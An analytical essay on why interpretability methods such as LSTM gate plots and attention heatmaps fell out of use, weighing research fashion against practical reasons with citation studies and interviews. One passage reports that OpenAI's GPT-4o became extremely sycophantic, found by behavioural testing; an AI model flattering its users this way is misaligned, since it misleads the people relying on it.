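Nearly all leading language models in 2026 compute attention weights, and far more of them than the classifiers of 2019 did. Researchers have even derived attention-style grids from Mamba. An attention heatmap no longer counts as a sufficient explanation of a prediction, but this can't be because models stopped computing attention weights.

A more plausible explanation for the decline is that stacking layers made individual attention maps harder to trace to the input. But recurrent models already had this flaw in a different form.

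Criticism reduced trust in the simple reading of attention weights more than it reduced its use. In 2020, a year after the main criticisms, Abnar and Zuidema still called visualizing attention weights the easiest and most popular approach. In 2026, Basu and Chakraborty recommended attention for some tasks, provided that people first check it on their own model and data. Singh also warns against equating visible weights with a causal explanation. Attention patterns have remained more trusted in circuit research, where researchers can use interventions to show that a description of them is wrong.

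## Research fashion as an explanation

Researchers stopped using gate plots without any known refutation of them, and most ignored the gates when language models began using them again. Fashion may explain this, meaning that researchers changed topics for reasons other than the method's dependence on one architecture or a flaw in the method.

### Three premises

The argument from fashion runs as follows:

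1. Researchers study the leading models.
2. They take up the topics and methods of prominent groups.
3. They read and cite mostly recent work.

If all three are true, a sound method that runs on current models can still lose its users. Suppose a well-known group analyses a new kind of model with a new technique. Newcomers learn that technique and cite the papers that introduced it, and a few years later hardly anyone knows that an older technique would have worked too.

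The first premise alone doesn't describe fashion, because many people rely on the leading models, which is a good reason to study them. Someone who stops plotting forget gates because the model they need to understand has none is responding to the method's dependence on an architecture. Someone who drops a sound method because it takes too long on a large model also has a reason other than fashion. The second premise is ambiguous, because a group may be prominent because its methods work. Copying the group counts as fashion only if people would have copied it whatever its results.

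Several kinds of evidence could distinguish fashion from a reasonable change of priorities. If researchers moved to new models for good reasons, they should have kept using the methods that run on those models and withstand criticism. If researchers later reinvent an abandoned method and find it useful, it was probably applicable all along. A sudden rise in a method's use after a prominent group adopts it would also point to fashion, if the group's results were no better than earlier ones.

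### Interest in interpretability was growing

Interpretability as a whole stayed in fashion. *From Insights to Actions* counted the papers on interpretability and analysis at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), and found 90 in 2020 and 160 in 2023. This growth of 77.8% was the fastest of any subject track that had existed since 2020.

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), the first BlackboxNLP workshop on interpretability took place in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops in the field. Interest in interpretability was therefore rising in the same years that language researchers left the LSTM and critics attacked attention weights.

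The count covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems and doesn't separate them by method. It leaves out machine learning conferences, the BlackboxNLP workshop and blog posts.

The same study's survey of 138 people is more informative about particular methods. Respondents named papers that had influenced their own work, and 29 papers came up more than once. About seven of these (24%) involved probing. Researchers were already using probes on language models in 2016, around the time of the LSTM gate plots, and probes work on any architecture. If age alone had put methods out of fashion, probing should have faded too.

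Probing also survived serious criticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe experiments in which badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Seven papers are a small sample, though, and a respondent may have named a paper that mattered to them years earlier.

### How quickly older papers lose citations

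*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) measured the age of citations in about 71,500 NLP papers. About 62% of the cited papers had appeared within the previous five years. A paper's annual citations typically peaked one year after publication, then halved about every four years. At that rate, a paper from 2015 would get about a quarter as many citations in 2024 as in 2016. Highly cited papers continue to be cited for longer, so citations of the best-known LSTM studies may have fallen more slowly.

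The share of citations going to papers at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Singh and colleagues worry that the field is neglecting good older work, but acknowledge that they can't measure this directly, because only an expert can judge whether a particular paper should have cited something older.

However, language researchers may not be unusual. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared about 300,000 papers from 15 fields. The table gives the average age, in years, of the papers cited in five of those fields.

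| Field of the citing papers | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.15 |
| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.93 |
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.61 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 12.95 | 14.23 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.93 | 17.17 |

In every AI field that Nguyen and Eger examined, papers came to cite much more recent work. The same shift appeared among the references that an automatic classifier identified as most important to the citing paper. Nguyen and Eger attribute the shift to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge, and they reject the explanation that it reflects a bias peculiar to language research.

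A simple calculation supports them. Suppose researchers chose their references at random from everything published so far, and the literature doubled every $T$ years. The average age of a reference would be

$$\frac{T}{\ln 2}$$

The average age of existing papers would be 14.4 years if the literature doubled every ten years, and 5.8 years if it doubled every four. Citations can therefore get much younger without anyone preferring new work. The number of language-processing papers in Nguyen and Eger's source grew about 32-fold between 2013 and 2022, although some of that growth may only mean that more people were posting preprints.

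The two studies found the same direction of change but different levels. Nguyen and Eger report that in 2022, fewer than 4% of references in language processing were at least ten years old, far below Singh and colleagues' figure for the year before. The studies used different collections of papers, but that may not explain such a large gap.

Growth in the number of papers weakens the third premise as evidence that researchers prefer novelty. But if thousands of new papers are published, fewer people will come across a sound method from 2015. This would still count as fashion by the definition above, even though nobody involved was following a trend.

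### Why researchers change methods

In *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to find causes in the publication record. They extracted the names of tasks, methods, data sets and metrics from 55,366 papers and estimated which of these drove the rise and fall of 16 research tasks. For language modelling, the strongest influence was recurrent networks in 2003–2017 and transformers in 2018–2022.

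This fits the premise that researchers follow the leading models, but the evidence is thin. For machine translation in 2018–2022, the estimated effects of the four top causes all lay between 0.247 and 0.252, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. The 16 tasks did not include interpretability. Pramanick and colleagues left out funding and authors' institutions, so they can't test whether researchers follow prominent groups. Fashion and better performance would explain a strong influence of transformers equally well.

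Glenski and Volkova (2021), in *Identifying Causal Influences on Publication Trends and Behavior*, followed individual authors from 2014 to 2019 and estimated that publishing on bidirectional LSTMs made an author more likely to stop publishing on LSTMs the next year. Their two estimation methods gave effects of 0.71 and 0.88 for 2015, but −0.03 and 0.77 for 2019, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted.

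Even a solid result would reveal little about gates, because anyone could still plot the gates in a bidirectional LSTM. Researchers who stopped writing about "LSTMs" in this sense had changed the name of their topic more than the component they studied.

Glenski and Volkova similarly found that for most topics, including interpretability, publishing on a topic in one year led authors not to publish on it afterwards. They suggest that conferences reward novelty, and suspect that funding also matters, though they did not control for it. Some of the pattern may come from how it was measured, since an author can only abandon a topic after working on it.

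Interviews give a better view of motives. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers, who described a recurring cycle. After an influential paper appears, many people apply its method to one task after another, work that several interviewees called easy and low in status. Once the obvious applications run out, research on the method's faults, including its interpretability, becomes more prominent.

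This cycle could explain why several groups tested attention weights in 2019, when attention was already widespread. It couldn't explain the results, because fashion may affect when researchers look for a flaw but not whether the flaw exists.

The interviewees also described a growing concentration on a few models and tools. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, cited the BERT paper. No other paper had passed 27% in any year. One interviewee complained that "everybody collapses on this one approach" and abandons the rest. Another said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do".

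Convenient software is a practical reason to choose a method, but it has nothing to do with the method's validity. Tools for transformers were already in wide use when Mamba arrived, which may have put gate analysis at a disadvantage. But the interviews did not cover gate plots or any other method discussed here. Most interviewees were also established researchers at Western institutions, so people who had left the field because their approach fell out of favour had little chance of being interviewed.

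### How "mechanistic" came to name a community

The history of the term "mechanistic interpretability" gives more direct evidence that researchers follow prominent groups. Chris Olah coined the term and first used it publicly in 2020, in the series of articles that began with *Zoom In*. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were then losing credibility. The label therefore had a technical purpose, and was partly a response to criticism of methods such as guided backpropagation.

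Some of the researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic, and in 2021 the series turned from image networks to language models. By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic":

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the community that grew up around the term |
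| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

In "Mechanistic?" (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe write that the term "mechanistic", in its narrow cultural sense, describes a paper's authors "rather than their methods or objectives". One of their examples is a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the mechanistic interpretability community. Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic. This technique replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes. But he did not count the paper he credited with the technique, and other researchers had already used activation patching on neural networks in 2020.

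The study of circuits was a departure from saliency maps in computer vision, but in language research it continued existing work on neurons, attention heads and probes. Many newcomers didn't know this work. Some came from outside machine learning because they worried about the risks of AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. Reading lists in popular introductions to the field often started with work from 2021 or 2022. Established NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods.

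When researchers reinvent an older interpretability method, this suggests that the method still works on current models and that people had overlooked it for reasons unrelated to its quality. But reinvention also limits what fashion can explain, because an idea that people keep reinventing hasn't declined, even if its early papers have lost readers.

Money and career prospects also mattered. Charities gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research, and students were keen to work on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many NLP researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label in response. They also observe that work from Anthropic often sets the community's agenda.

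Their history is partly a participant's account, since Wiegreffe co-wrote *Attention is not not Explanation*, and it takes some of its evidence from social media posts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later survey, also describes the clash, but adds the newcomers' reply that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Contrary to their history, it also says that academics have not broadly adopted the label.

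Saliency methods have returned. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the mechanistic interpretability community now uses gradient-based attribution, the approach Olah had wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from. Gradients had been available in every architecture, so the return of an architectural component cannot explain the revival. Fashion may have changed, or researchers may have found a new use for gradients.

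### From cells to neurons to features

The practice of interpreting individual units is older than any of its names. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by the value of single LSTM cells. Later researchers looked for meaningful neurons in transformers, and since 2023 many have studied the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activations.

All of these researchers look for a number inside the network that rises and falls with something a person can recognize. If $x$ is the vector of activations at one position, reading unit $i$ means looking at $x_i$. A typical sparse autoencoder learns many directions $w_j$ and computes

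$$f_j=\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

Reading a single unit with positive values is the special case in which one entry of $w_j$ is 1, the rest are 0, and $b_j$ is 0.

The general form can recover quantities stored across several cells, which the special case can't. In an earlier example, two cells held 3 and 1, and the network stored sentiment as their sum and another quantity as their difference. Neither cell alone gives either quantity, but a feature with the direction (1, 1) gives the sentiment, 4, and one with the direction (1, −1) gives the other quantity, 2.

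The stated reason for this change was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity, and sparse autoencoders were meant to separate them. Sparse autoencoders seem to be progress, at least in what they can express, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that they inherit some old difficulties. They rely on the assumptions that the network represents concepts as directions and that few of these are active at once, and researchers still need expensive interventions to show that a feature affects the output.

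Researchers also kept interpreting single units after the LSTM declined, because doing so never required gates. This fits the dependence explanation, which predicts that only the parts of LSTM analysis that needed gates would disappear with them.

Fashion probably affected when work on sparse autoencoders took off. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers had been interested in sparse representations since at least 2018, but a flurry of work on sparse autoencoders followed Anthropic's promising results in 2023. Researchers may have responded to the company's prominence, or its results may have been better than the earlier ones. Comparing the earlier techniques with the 2023 one on the same model would help separate these explanations. Without that comparison, fashion plausibly explains how fast the idea spread and who got the credit, but not why researchers wanted something better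 than single neurons.

### Topics that came back, and priorities in 2025

A loss of popularity is weak evidence that an idea is bad. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several topics that were neglected before they became central to AI. People once mocked neural networks as a dead end. Language generation was a niche subject, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, was deeply unfashionable until 2022. Potts therefore hesitates to dismiss any area.

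These examples are a biased sample, because a list of topics that returned leaves out those that never did. New results can also bring a topic back. AlexNet's large lead in the 2012 ImageNet contest gave people a good reason to reconsider neural networks. Gate analysis has had no comparable success on Mamba.

Potts wrote his essay for a meeting on the next five years of interpretability, which Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organized. He wanted researchers to look for methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement" and to "diversify away from AI safety". One of his reasons was an episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Behavioural testing revealed the problem, and changes to the model's training and instructions fixed it. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part.

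Potts acknowledges that his first recommendation favours some approaches over others. A gate plot can be accurate without giving anyone an idea for a better model. Deconvolution does well by this standard, since Potts counts Zeiler and Fergus's improved image classifier among the field's successes. Deconvolution therefore can't have lost standing simply because it was never useful.

Anthropic's researchers changed their emphasis in 2025, when Kamath and colleagues set out to explain the attention patterns that the company's earlier work had taken as given. This change is a poor example of fashion because it addressed a specific gap, even if a prominent group's choice then influences what others study.

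### The problem of unchecked causes

Fashion is defined by the absence of other explanations, so anyone who hasn't looked for other causes can find it almost anywhere. In the citation studies, for example, the shift towards recent papers looked like a habit of language researchers until Nguyen and Eger compared their field with others and found the same shift throughout AI, where the literature was growing fast.

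Gate plots are the most plausible case of fashion among the methods covered here, but researchers also had practical reasons to choose other methods, and these could account for much of the decline. Few cells were readable, models became too large to inspect by eye, probes could find information spread over many cells, and the states of newer recurrent models are harder to read.

The more suggestive evidence comes from cases where researchers didn't plot a gate even though the plot could have answered their question. Nagaraj and colleagues, for example, suggested that certain features reset Mamba's state, but they didn't plot the gate to check. They may not have thought of it, or they may have lacked the time or the software. Neither a single omission nor a citation count can show which. A more direct approach would be to ask people who plotted LSTM gates before 2019 why they stopped, and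 people who now study Mamba whether they considered plotting its gates.
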